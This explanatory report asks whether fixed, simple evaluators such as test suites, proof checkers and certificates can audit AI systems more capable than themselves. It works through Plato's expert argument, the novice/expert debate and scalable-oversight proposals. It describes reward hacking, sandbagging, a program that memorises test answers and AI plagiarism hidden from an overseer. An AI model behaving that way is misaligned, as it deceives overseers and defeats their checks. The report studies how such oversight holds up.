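# Can simple, fixed evaluators check more capable AI systems?

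## What it means to check an AI system with a fixed rule or a learned auditor

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about what it did or can do, and using that evidence to reach a verdict. Until recently, the verdict mostly came from people who knew the task better than the system did, such as fraud analysts grading fraud detectors or doctors grading diagnostic models. This stops working once a system outperforms its graders. Scalable oversight research studies how weaker supervisors can reliably supervise stronger AI systems. One question in this field is whether the supervisor has to be intelligent at all. A rule that a person can read and nobody trained may be able to check a far more capable system, or auditing may always require an auditor at least as intelligent as the system it audits.

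*How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen's 2025 practitioner's survey in the magazine ACM Queue, uses the example of an AI system that writes a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A test suite, which pairs inputs with their correct outputs, can check the program by running it on 15 and 20 and checking whether the result is 5. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to score another model's answers, reads the code and returns an assessment of whether it is correct.

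The test suite checks only what the program returns on the listed inputs. If the program crashes or returns 4, the suite rejects it, however convincing the code looks. But a program that stored the listed inputs with their answers and returned zero for everything else would pass. Real suites also accept programs that don't solve the problem. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, audited a benchmark of 460 programming problems before using it. An empty function passed the tests on 9 of the 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a placeholder value passed on 17 more. The tests also rejected the benchmark's own reference solution on 59 problems.

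A judge model could easily spot the stored table, or a line that opens a network connection for no reason. But it doesn't run the program, and it can misread the code. Crupi and colleagues had eight language models judge 2,686 functions each, and the best of them, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong ones. That model is now old, so the figure is out of date. Judge models can still be useful for choosing training data. In the preprint *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), programs they picked worked about as well for training as programs picked by structured test suites.

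Huyen calls this kind of test functional correctness and advises using it wherever a task allows. For other tasks, she describes AI judges and comparative evaluation, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers without scoring either.

### Why the question presses in 2026

The volume of work that needs checking has grown very quickly. Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now start more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) on GitHub, up from 17 percent in March 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, which relays GitHub's annual report. The tasks are getting longer as well. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Machines already do much of the checking.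 In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

Measurements of AI capability also depend on the evaluator. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a mechanical pass or fail and so overstate how well AI systems do messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of tests by the evaluation nonprofit METR, similarly reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It would therefore be rash,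 for now, to assume that capable systems will supply the checks that people lack.

### Fixed, simple and interpretable

In this report, an evaluator is anything that takes in evidence about a system and returns a verdict or a score. A fixed check is an evaluator that follows a rule people wrote, rather than one learned from data, and always gives the same verdict for the same input. Its input is often a reading from a sensor, an instrument that reports one defined quantity, such as a log entry, a test result or a network connection. A learned auditor is a trained model that judges another system's outputs, reasoning or internals. Judge models are the most common kind.

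Discussion of "simple, fixed evaluators" conflates three properties. Whether a rule is fixed depends on where it came from and whether it gives the same verdict each time it judges the same case. Whether it is simple depends on how much machinery it needs. A rule is interpretable if a person can read it, predict its verdict on a new case and explain that verdict.

| Evaluator | Fixed? | Simple? | Interpretable? |
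|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test (one input, one expected output) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checker | Yes | Often, at its core | Yes, to a specialist |
| Spending limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library that compares mathematical answers | Yes | No | In principle |
| Linear probe | No, trained | Yes | Partly |
| Frozen judge model | No, trained | No | No |

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. The proof is a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make the answer easy to check. Computer scientists call the stronger party that makes the claim the prover, and the weaker party that decides whether to accept it the verifier. A spending limit is a simpler check in which a sensor reports the sum an agent is about to pay, and the rule blocks the payment if the sum exceeds the limit. *Law at the Speed of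 AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, has a rule engine evaluate deterministic rules of this kind and allows no learned component to override its verdict.

The terms in the lower half of the table are misleading. A linear probe takes the numbers that a neural network produces internally as it processes a text, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but the weights come from training on labelled examples, and a person cannot tell from reading them what the probe is responding to.

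A frozen judge model is one that its developers have stopped changing. Huyen describes the problem that freezing solves. If an application's score rises from 90 to 92 percent in a month and the judge may have changed, nobody can tell whether the application improved. But a frozen judge is still a trained model, and nobody wrote down the rule it applies. The same judge with the same instructions can also return different scores on two runs.

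A rule can also be fixed without anyone understanding it well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a preprint survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of the software that decides whether two mathematical answers are equal. Two configurations of one library gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of a set of correct, reworded answers. One checker used a human-written rule that always wrongly accepted answers that were off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

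Test suites that a language model writes count here as fixed in operation and learned in origin. Anyone can read them and they do not change, but a trained system chose their contents. Their errors differ from those in suites that people write.

### False passes, false alarms and the specification gap

Evaluators make two kinds of error. A false pass is a bad output or system that the evaluator accepts, and a false alarm is a good one that it rejects or flags. These names avoid confusion, because papers on reward checking call a false pass a false positive, while papers on detecting misbehaviour call it a false negative.

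Gupta and Joshi report a pair of measurements that makes a convenient worked case. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker produced no false passes and 10.4 percent false alarms, while a language model doing the same job produced 33.6 percent false passes and 16.2 percent false alarms. Take those as rates, the first over wrong answers and the second over correct ones, and apply them to an imaginary batch of 1,000 answers of which half are correct:

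| | Rule-based checker | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 448 | 419 |
| Correct answers rejected (false alarms) | 52 | 81 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false passes) | 0 | 168 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 500 | 332 |

The judge model accepts 587 answers, of which 168, or 29 percent, are wrong. That share depends on how many answers in the batch are correct, as well as on the judge. If the problems were so hard that only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, a judge with the same error rates would accept about 302 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, so nearly four in five accepted answers would be wrong.

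One number sums up how much a verdict tells. Write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdict carries no information, such as a rule that accepts everything. Here the rule-based checker scores 0.90 and the judge model 0.50. J treats the two errors as equally costly, which they seldom are. A false alarm on a homework answer wastes a minute; a false pass on code that controls a power station may do a great deal worse.

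Gupta and Joshi find that whether a check tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it, so it would be a mistake to assume that fixed checks err by rejecting and learned auditors by accepting. Short test suites let wrong programs through. When researchers added enough tests to make HumanEval, a well-known set of Python problems, 80 times larger in test count, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 percent. Test suites written by language models tend to reject correct programs. In the preprint *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), such suites caught 94 to 99.8 percent of wrong programs but accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct ones. Tests written by people can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI traces some false alarms to tests that programmers wrote to validate one particular change, which reject other sound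 solutions.

Most errors of a fixed check come from a specification gap, the difference between what the check tests and what its designer wanted. In a self-published study, METR (2026) measured this gap for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades repairs to real software by running tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68 percent of human repairs that the projects had merged). Some of the rejected repairs were badly styled, which the tests didn't check, while others broke neighbouring code or failed to fix the problem. The maintainers also reviewed repairs that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected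 a valid repair on only one. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents had no chance to revise their work, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Fixed rules and learned auditors go wrong in different ways. A unit test that runs as written applies its rule without error, so its mistakes come from what the rule leaves out or wrongly requires. A judge model can misjudge a case even when its instructions match the designer's aim exactly. Gupta and Joshi point out that when a judge scores against a written list of criteria, using a better judge reduces misjudgement but doesn't correct criteria that are wrong.

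### What "a smarter auditor" could mean

Huyen raises the intuitive idea that whoever grades an exam should know more than whoever takes it. This is hard to assess until we specify what the grader should have more of.

On one reading, the auditor needs the same knowledge as the system, or at least the knowledge that decides the case. Plato's argument that only an expert can judge an expert is an example of this view. The requirement can be easy to meet. Someone who knows that the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 is 5 can grade a program that computes greatest common divisors on that input without being able to write the program, and an answer key can contain the same knowledge without being able to compute anything.

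On a stricter reading, the auditor must be able to do the task about as well as the system it checks. A second copy of the audited model automatically meets that standard, but it may share the first copy's blind spots and preferences. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10 percent higher win rate, and Claude-v1 favoured its own with a 25 percent higher win rate.

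On the strictest reading, an auditor must be more capable than the system it checks. Huyen points out that nothing would then be eligible to judge the strongest model. This makes the requirement a much bolder claim than the remark about exams suggests.

The capability gap is how much more capable the audited system is than its evaluator on a given task. The task matters because writing a program and checking its output are different tasks. A test suite can catch a program that returns 4 instead of 5, even though it can't write one. Huyen notes that some people generalise from such cases that judging is easier than generating, just as most people can recognise a good song without being able to compose one. She leaves open whether a judge can be weaker than the model it judges, although many teams already use cheaper models to evaluate expensive ones.

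### What the answer turns on

Fixed checks are likely to work in some of these cases and not in others, depending mostly on which property the evaluator checks, what it can observe, and whether the audited system adapts to the check.

How well a fixed rule can check an AI system depends partly on the property being checked. A spending limit can be used to check conclusively whether a payment exceeded 500 dollars, but not whether the purchase was wise, however cleverly the rule is written. Most properties that people care about fall somewhere between these, and a rule can cover only part of them.

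Even an intelligent evaluator is limited by what it can observe. Mahran (2026), in the single-author preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states as a lemma that if two cases look the same to an evaluator, anything it computes from what it perceives must also be the same for both. The program with the stored table and a genuine divisor program return identical results on the listed inputs, so an evaluator that receives only those results cannot tell them apart. An evaluator that also receives the code, or the result on one further input, can. A more intelligent auditor may draw finer distinctions from the same evidence, but a simple sensor in the right place can supply a distinction that the evidence did not contain.

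Evidence that a checker works well is most likely to stop holding when the system being checked adapts to it. The system may learn to score well without doing what the check was meant to reward, which is called reward hacking, or it may deliberately perform below its ability in an evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, in training, the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the system can find and reproduce them. A test suite with a few holes may work well for years when programmers never try to exploit them, but the same suite can have a very different rate of false passes when it checks a system under pressure to pass.

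## The argument from Plato that only an expert can judge an expert

The claim that only an expert can judge an expert goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue about temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense. Critias, one of the speakers, defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what counts as knowledge and what doesn't, with no other subject. Socrates asks what use that would be. It ought at least to help its owner tell people who know something from people who only claim to, so he considers whether it could separate a real doctor from an impostor. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1927, the argument (170a to 171c in the standard numbering) runs like this:

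1. Each science differs from the others by its subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. To find out whether someone is a doctor, one must therefore examine him on cases of health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
3. Nobody can answer either question without the art of medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell a true doctor from a false one.
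5. A person who has only the science of science does not have the art of medicine.
6. So that person cannot tell a true doctor from a false one.

Socrates also says the examiner can't test the doctor by asking him about medicine as a science. The two speakers have already assigned knowledge about sciences to temperance, which leaves the doctor knowing only about health and disease, so the examiner has to test him on cases.

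The last line depends on the word "only" in line 5. Socrates allows that a temperate person who had also studied medicine could judge a doctor, and he later suggests that such a person might examine others more reliably on subjects he had learnt himself. He grants that there is a science of science just to keep the discussion going, and soon says that the whole inquiry may have been worthless. So the *Charmides* argues against an all-purpose examiner who knows no subject. The slogan that only an expert can judge an expert comes from lines 1 to 4, which don't mention temperance.

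In those lines, Plato requires a judge to know the same art as the person judged, and doesn't mention greater intelligence. He writes that a person can "only distinguish one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can". By that standard, a mediocre doctor can judge brilliant ones. Anyone who cites Plato for the view that an auditor must be smarter than the system it audits is adding a premise to his argument.

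### Ancient replies

Aristotle discusses the same claim in the third book of the *Politics*, while asking whether ordinary citizens are fit to judge public affairs. Lane (2024), in the public lecture *Experts in Politics*, sets out one of his answers, which distinguishes people with a general education in medicine, those who practise it and the few who have mastered it. Lane reads Aristotle as implying that someone in any of these groups can judge even the most expert doctor, much as a gymnastics judge can score athletes who are better than she ever was. This answer keeps a weak form of premise 3, since the judge still needs some knowledge of medicine, but it allows a capability gap, possibly a large one.

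Aristotle's better-known answer, in *A Treatise on Government* (an older English title for the *Politics*), denies premise 3 for certain arts. He observes that the head of the family who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, that a steersman judges a tiller better than its maker, and that the cook is not the best judge of a feast. In these cases someone without the maker's art can find out whether the maker acted rightly. Aristotle limits the point to arts whose products outsiders understand, and medicine may not be one of them. He also suggests that people who each know less than the specialists may together judge as well as the specialists do, provided that the crowd is not "very brutal indeed".

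In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930–37), Socrates distinguishes the arts of using a thing, making it and imitating it. He argues that the excellence of any implement lies in its use, so the user knows most about it. A flute-player, for example, tells the flute-maker which flutes play well and what to make. The maker gets correct belief by listening to the player, but only the player has knowledge.

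This also denies premise 3, but it replaces one kind of expertise with another, since someone who can't play the flute can't test flutes. Also, the *Charmides* is about how to tell whether a person has an art, while the *Republic* is about how to tell whether a product is good. Judging products helps identify experts only if good and bad practitioners make visibly different products. A tenant will notice a leaking roof within a year, but may not learn that a beam is too weak until it gives way. Patients have even more trouble judging their doctors, because many of them would have recovered without treatment.

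In the same passage of the *Republic*, an ignorant crowd fails as an evaluator. It approves of the work of an imitator, who knows neither how to use a thing nor how to make it and produces whatever looks beautiful to the crowd. A few lines later, Socrates notes that a straight stick looks bent in water and that measuring, counting and weighing protect people from such appearances. A ruler has no intelligence, but it corrects a mistake that a clever observer's eyes keep making. Plato credits the part of the soul that calculates, which is fair because somebody still has to know what to measure and what the reading means.

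Socrates' own practice conflicts with premise 2. He claimed no expertise, yet he questioned generals about courage and found flaws in their accounts. Lane describes his method as looking for contradictions among a person's claims, which doesn't require knowing which claims are true. Henry's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Socrates the Expert*, argues that the dialogues contain a whole decision procedure for recognising experts and that Socrates was himself an expert in using it. Cross-examination can expose a fraud who contradicts himself, but it can't certify anyone as an expert, because a fraud may be consistent.

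### Novices and rival experts

Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001) traces it to the *Charmides* in his article *Experts*, and asks how a layperson, without becoming an expert, could be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had called such trust necessarily blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by third parties (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

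Premise 2 doesn't apply to most of this evidence, because the novice doesn't examine the expert on medicine. Bias is the easiest case. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that difference without knowing any oncology.

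Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the novice's best evidence, and they bear directly on premise 3. He calls a statement esoteric if novices can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. The same statement can change from one to the other. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If someone's statements of this sort keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has some special method, without learning what it is. Successful repairs to cars or air conditioners support the same inference. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the number of possible answers is huge, as it was for the series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can use those experts' opinions to judge others.

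Agreement among experts is harder to use, and Goldman gives a short probability argument to show why. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each asserting it. A novice who hears both should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

Suppose two experts, X and Y, each assert H 80 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. If a novice starts from even odds, hearing X assert H raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If Y reached the same view independently, hearing Y assert it too raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if Y repeats whatever X says, Y's agreement is equally likely whether H is true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Y's agreement also adds nothing even if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether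 H is true or false. The same arithmetic would apply to a panel of learned auditors that are all copies of one model. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument, which he thinks rests on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) is more pessimistic. Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people use them all the time, but argues that they can't help a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust, because applying them properly takes expertise the novice lacks.

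Levy finds problems with each criterion. A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and how much reliance is healthy differs between subfields. People who appeal to a higher panel of experts still have to decide whom on the panel to trust. Each side can accuse the other of bias. Even track records can mislead. For example, a driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but that doesn't show that the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that the criteria let people extend their existing trust to new sources, which helps those who started out trusting the right people but does little for anyone else.

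Levy and Goldman disagree less than it seems, because Levy is writing about disputes that last. He points out that disputes tend to end early when anyone can read the record, so the ones that remain are those where the record is unclear or one side has worked to obscure it. This doesn't count against Goldman's eclipse example. Levy himself mentions that he can easily see whether ChatGPT is working or has broken down, though he has little hope of understanding how it works. He also concedes in a footnote that choosing between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer from scratch.

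His pessimism does seem right for audits of a capable AI system that has some reason to appear trustworthy. Such a system will produce the fluent arguments and ready rebuttals that Levy expects from a skilled impostor, so an evaluator that relies on them will be prone to false passes. The quality of the system's arguments is much weaker evidence than an outcome it couldn't arrange.

### Handing alignment research to an AI

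A version of the *Charmides* argument appears in a dispute about whether AI systems could do the research needed to make AI safe. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that the main obstacle would be the ignorance of the humans receiving the work. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects that humans asking an AI to solve alignment would be in the same position.

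He argues that it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan or a confident fool. With an AI, the corresponding task is choosing which behaviour to prompt or reward, so people who can't recognise good alignment research can't reliably train a model to produce it. They also won't notice that they have failed, so they can't use the usual remedy of seeing what went wrong and fixing it.

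Wentworth gives an example in which someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan the model proposed. The model is an older type that only continues text, so it writes whatever would plausibly follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and confirms that it is only predicting text and isn't planning to deceive anyone, and their boss concludes that the answer can be trusted. The colleague is right about the model, but the inspection doesn't show whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler.

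He writes that the best solution is for the client to be an expert too, but that partial knowledge helps in proportion to how much the client has. He doesn't ask for an auditor smarter than the AI, and he describes the trouble as the default rather than a certainty. His position is close to Aristotle's view of the educated layman.

The first objection in the comments, from Jonathan Paulson, is that the argument proves too much, since people regularly buy intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. They can do this because it is often easier to be confident that a job is done correctly than to do it. No single person could design an iPhone, including Tim Cook, who succeeded Steve Jobs at Apple. Wentworth replies that the buyer usually could have done the work, or wants a standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where the client is ignorant, he thinks success mostly comes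 from standard methods and from other experts noticing mistakes. Placebos easily fool patients, for instance, but other doctors have some idea of what ought to work, so the judges are still experts, as in the *Charmides*.

He then weakens his condition. The person in charge must be able to do any individual piece of the job, down to the level of standard parts, but need not be able to do the whole job. Wentworth guesses that Jobs could do this, that his successor can't, and that this is a major reason Apple hasn't had another product as important. The guess is about one company, and he offers no data for it.

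A commenter called DirectedEvolution makes the better objection that some things are hard to build but easy to judge. Apollo 11 was extremely difficult to engineer, but anyone could see the astronauts land on the moon and come home. An mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 was hard to design, but a conventional trial could show that it worked. A non-expert with money could have commissioned either by offering a reward, provided that the goal was achievable, the reward could attract capable people and a non-expert could check the result. The commenter applies these conditions to a failure Wentworth had discussed elsewhere, Louis XV's inability to buy a smallpox vaccine at any price. A vaccine was possible and the king was rich, but nobody at the time had a standard way to measure whether a medicine worked.

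That last case is more useful than the successes. An ignorant buyer of a vaccine today relies on the clinical trial, a procedure that experts developed over a long time and others can now follow. Because experts designed the check, whoever reads the result doesn't need their expertise.

Wentworth largely accepts this, and their remaining disagreement is narrow. Both agree that no such test exists yet for alignment. DirectedEvolution says that nobody can eyeball a proposed solution and that bad ones can seem compelling. Wentworth advises people to study alignment until they know enough to verify more of it. He doubts that they can avoid this by having an AI design the verification, since they would then have to judge the AI's plan. His uncle's experience shows what a client without expertise can and can't judge. The uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for tracking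 his customers. He could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell which developer to hire instead.

### Overseers that are smarter than the agent

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, required a smarter overseer in his proposals from the start. In his scheme of iterated amplification, a human first trains an AI that is weaker than she is. Once the AI becomes useful, she works with several copies of it as assistants, and together they train the next version. If all goes well, this team is always smarter than the single system it is training. Christiano treats the smarter overseer as an engineering target, assumed because it makes the problem easier, and his reasoning does not prove that a weaker one must fail.

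Having a smarter overseer isn't enough either. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopaedia-style summary of the problem, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A takes an action y and receives a reward B(y), but B wants A to maximise U(y). From A's point of view, maximising B(y) is the same as maximising U(y) if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't predict where B's scores will be wrong. *Informed oversight* argues that this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A.

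Christiano's example is an AI trained to make original art. The overseer wants to reward original pictures but can't tell them from plagiarised ones. An AI that copies a little-known painting knows which painting it copied, while the overseer, however clever, would have to find that painting among all the pictures in the world. To be safe from such copying, the overseer needs to know every particular thing the AI knows, which general intelligence doesn't guarantee. Premise 3 of the *Charmides* similarly requires specific knowledge.

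*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a proposal in response to Christiano, shows how a poor detector might still be enough. It borrows Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment should grow as its certainty shrinks. Suppose a forbidden action gains the agent 1 point and the overseer detects it once in 1,000 times. If the penalty is 2,000 points, the expected penalty is 2 points, so an agent that maximises its expected score will avoid the action. The overseer doesn't have to be smarter than the agent, or even good at detection, as long as it sometimes catches the forbidden action.

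The proposal is a theoretical argument with no experiment, and it works only under certain conditions. The agent must know that the action is forbidden and must respond to average outcomes. If the detector never catches a certain trick, no penalty will protect against it. If the detector also wrongly flags one permitted action in 2,000, the agent loses an average of 1 point per permitted action and may learn to do nothing. So the detector can be weak, but it has to flag forbidden actions far more often than permitted ones.

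### The regress of auditors

Huyen points out that if every system needs an auditor strictly more capable than itself, the strongest system has no auditor. Adding a stronger auditor doesn't solve this, because the new auditor is then the strongest system and has no auditor of its own.

The regress rules out believing both that auditing always takes a smarter auditor and that a good enough supply of auditors will eventually cover every system. It doesn't refute the requirement for a smarter auditor. Someone could accept both the requirement and the regress, and conclude that nobody will be able to audit the most capable AI and that people had better not build it.

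It also depends on the premise that Plato never used. A rule that requires a judge from the same art can cover even the best doctor, because doctors can examine one another. But if AI systems come to practise an art that no human has learnt, the only judges who qualify under that rule will be other AI systems, and people outside the group will be Levy's novices.

The capability gap differs from task to task, so the regress does not require an auditor to be better at everything than the system it audits. The strongest coder could have an auditor that is better at finding faults but weaker at coding. Iterated amplification offers another way out of the regress, since a team can be more capable than any of its members. Experiments are needed to test whether a human with several AI assistants judges the next model's work better than that model does.

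A second regress concerns trust, and making auditors smarter doesn't help with it. If people rely on a learned auditor because another learned auditor approved it, they need a reason to rely on the second one too. Levy finds the same difficulty in appeals to higher panels of experts. A fixed check can end the regress because a person can read the rule instead of relying on another machine to approve it. But reading the rule won't show whether it tests the right thing, so the specification gap remains.

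A single clear exception refutes the claim that an auditor must always be smarter than the system it audits. A proof checker is such an exception because it rejects faulty proofs of theorems it could never have proved itself. The requirement may still hold, but only for work whose faults a simpler evaluator could not detect.

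## Certificates and proof checkers that are simpler than what they check

Checking an answer can take less work than finding it because the checker starts with the answer. Solving a sudoku may involve trying and abandoning hundreds of entries, but checking a finished grid only requires looking through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes for repeated digits. A child can do that for a puzzle she couldn't solve. For some tasks, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much work a check saves and prove how often it fails.

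### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the result. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is a billion. Faster methods exist, but none in practical use is nearly as fast as the check for matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

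Suppose a prover claims that the matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier does the following:

1. Toss a coin for each of n positions, and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are identical, and reject it otherwise.

The verifier multiplies a matrix by a column three times, without computing the product of A and B. For n by n matrices, each of these steps takes n² multiplications, so one check of a 1,000 by 1,000 product takes about three million.

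A correct C always passes the test, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row i and column j. The test accepts C only if every entry of D times r is zero. Entry i is d × rⱼ plus a sum s that depends on the other coin tosses. If we toss the coin for rⱼ last, s is already fixed, so the entry is s if the coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. Because d is not zero, at most one of these totals is zero, so the test rejects C at least half the time.

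Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the prover claims it is C, with rows (5, 5) and (10, 12). If r is (1, 1), A(Br) and Cr both equal (10, 22), so the verifier accepts the wrong answer. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) is (4, 10) but Cr is (5, 10), so the verifier rejects it. Two of the four possible columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), expose the error.

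Repeating the test with new coin flips halves the risk of a false pass each time, so after 20 checks the risk is at most 1 in 1,048,576. Those checks take the verifier 60 million multiplications, 6 percent of the number the schoolbook method needs. In the notation used earlier, ρ⁻ is 0 and ρ⁺ is below one in a million, so J is above 0.999999.

Nothing in the argument depends on who produced C. The probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the same bound covers a clerk's slip and an error that a far more intelligent adversary chose because it was the hardest to catch. The adversary must commit to C before the tosses, however. One that knew r would be (1, 1) could supply the wrong matrix in the example and be sure of passing. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that rounds its results needs some tolerance in step 4, and errors smaller than the tolerance will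 pass. (Because the test can give different verdicts on the same matrix, it counts as a fixed check only if the coin tosses are part of its input.)

Some other randomised tests offer much less protection. Fermat's test for prime numbers picks a random number a, raises it to the power n − 1 and divides by n. If n is prime, the remainder is 1 for every a from 1 to n − 1. Most composite numbers fail quickly, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for 320 of the 560 possible values of a, and some larger composites pass for nearly all of them. A prover that can choose n can pick one of these. When the audited system may be looking for the evaluator's weak points, the evaluator needs a guarantee that holds even for the worst possible input, as Freivalds' bound does for matrices.

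### Certificates, P and NP

Freivalds' verifier needs only the answer. For other tasks, the prover can make checking cheap by adding a certificate.

In the earlier example of greatest common divisors, a test suite accepted a program that had stored the listed answers, because the suite could only test inputs whose answers it held. Suppose the program must also return two multipliers with each answer. For the inputs 15 and 20, it could return 5 with the multipliers −1 and 1. The verifier confirms that 5 divides both inputs and that 15 × (−1) + 20 × 1 = 5. Any number that divides both 15 and 20 also divides the left side of that equation, so it divides 5 and can't be larger than 5. This check needs no answer key, so it works on inputs that nobody thought of in advance. Computer scientists call a program that justifies each answer this way a certifying algorithm. The program can still contain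 mistakes, but the verifier will reject every wrong answer.

| Claim | Certificate | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| A number is not prime | Two factors, both larger than 1 | Multiplies them |
| A logical formula can come out true | A value, true or false, for each variable | Evaluates the formula once |
| 5 is the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 | Two multipliers | Does two divisions and one sum |
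| Nobody can split a group into two teams without putting rivals together | A ring of rivals with an odd number of members | Confirms each rivalry and counts the ring |

Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public challenge, using computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result in less than a millisecond by multiplying the two factors.

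Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class in which every yes answer has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, since the verifier can ignore the certificate and answer the question itself. Nobody knows whether NP contains anything more, but most computer scientists think it does. If they are right, some problems have answers that can be checked in polynomial time but not found in polynomial time.

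The size of that gap is less certain than it was a year ago. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The hypothesis is, roughly, that the worst-case time needed to find a satisfying assignment for a standard kind of formula grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released the model's output for experts to study. If the disproof is correct, finding assignments is easier than most people assumed, although P and NP could still differ. Checking an assignment would be just as reliable, because the check doesn't depend on the search being hard.

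A more serious limit of certificates is that the definition of NP covers only yes answers. One assignment is enough to show that a formula can come out true, but to show that it can't, a prover has to rule out every assignment, and nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short for such claims. Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced an extreme example in 2016. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. For n = 7,824 the answer is yes, and the certificate is a colouring that fits in less than a kilobyte, but for n = 7,825 the answer is no, and their certificate took up about 200 terabytes.

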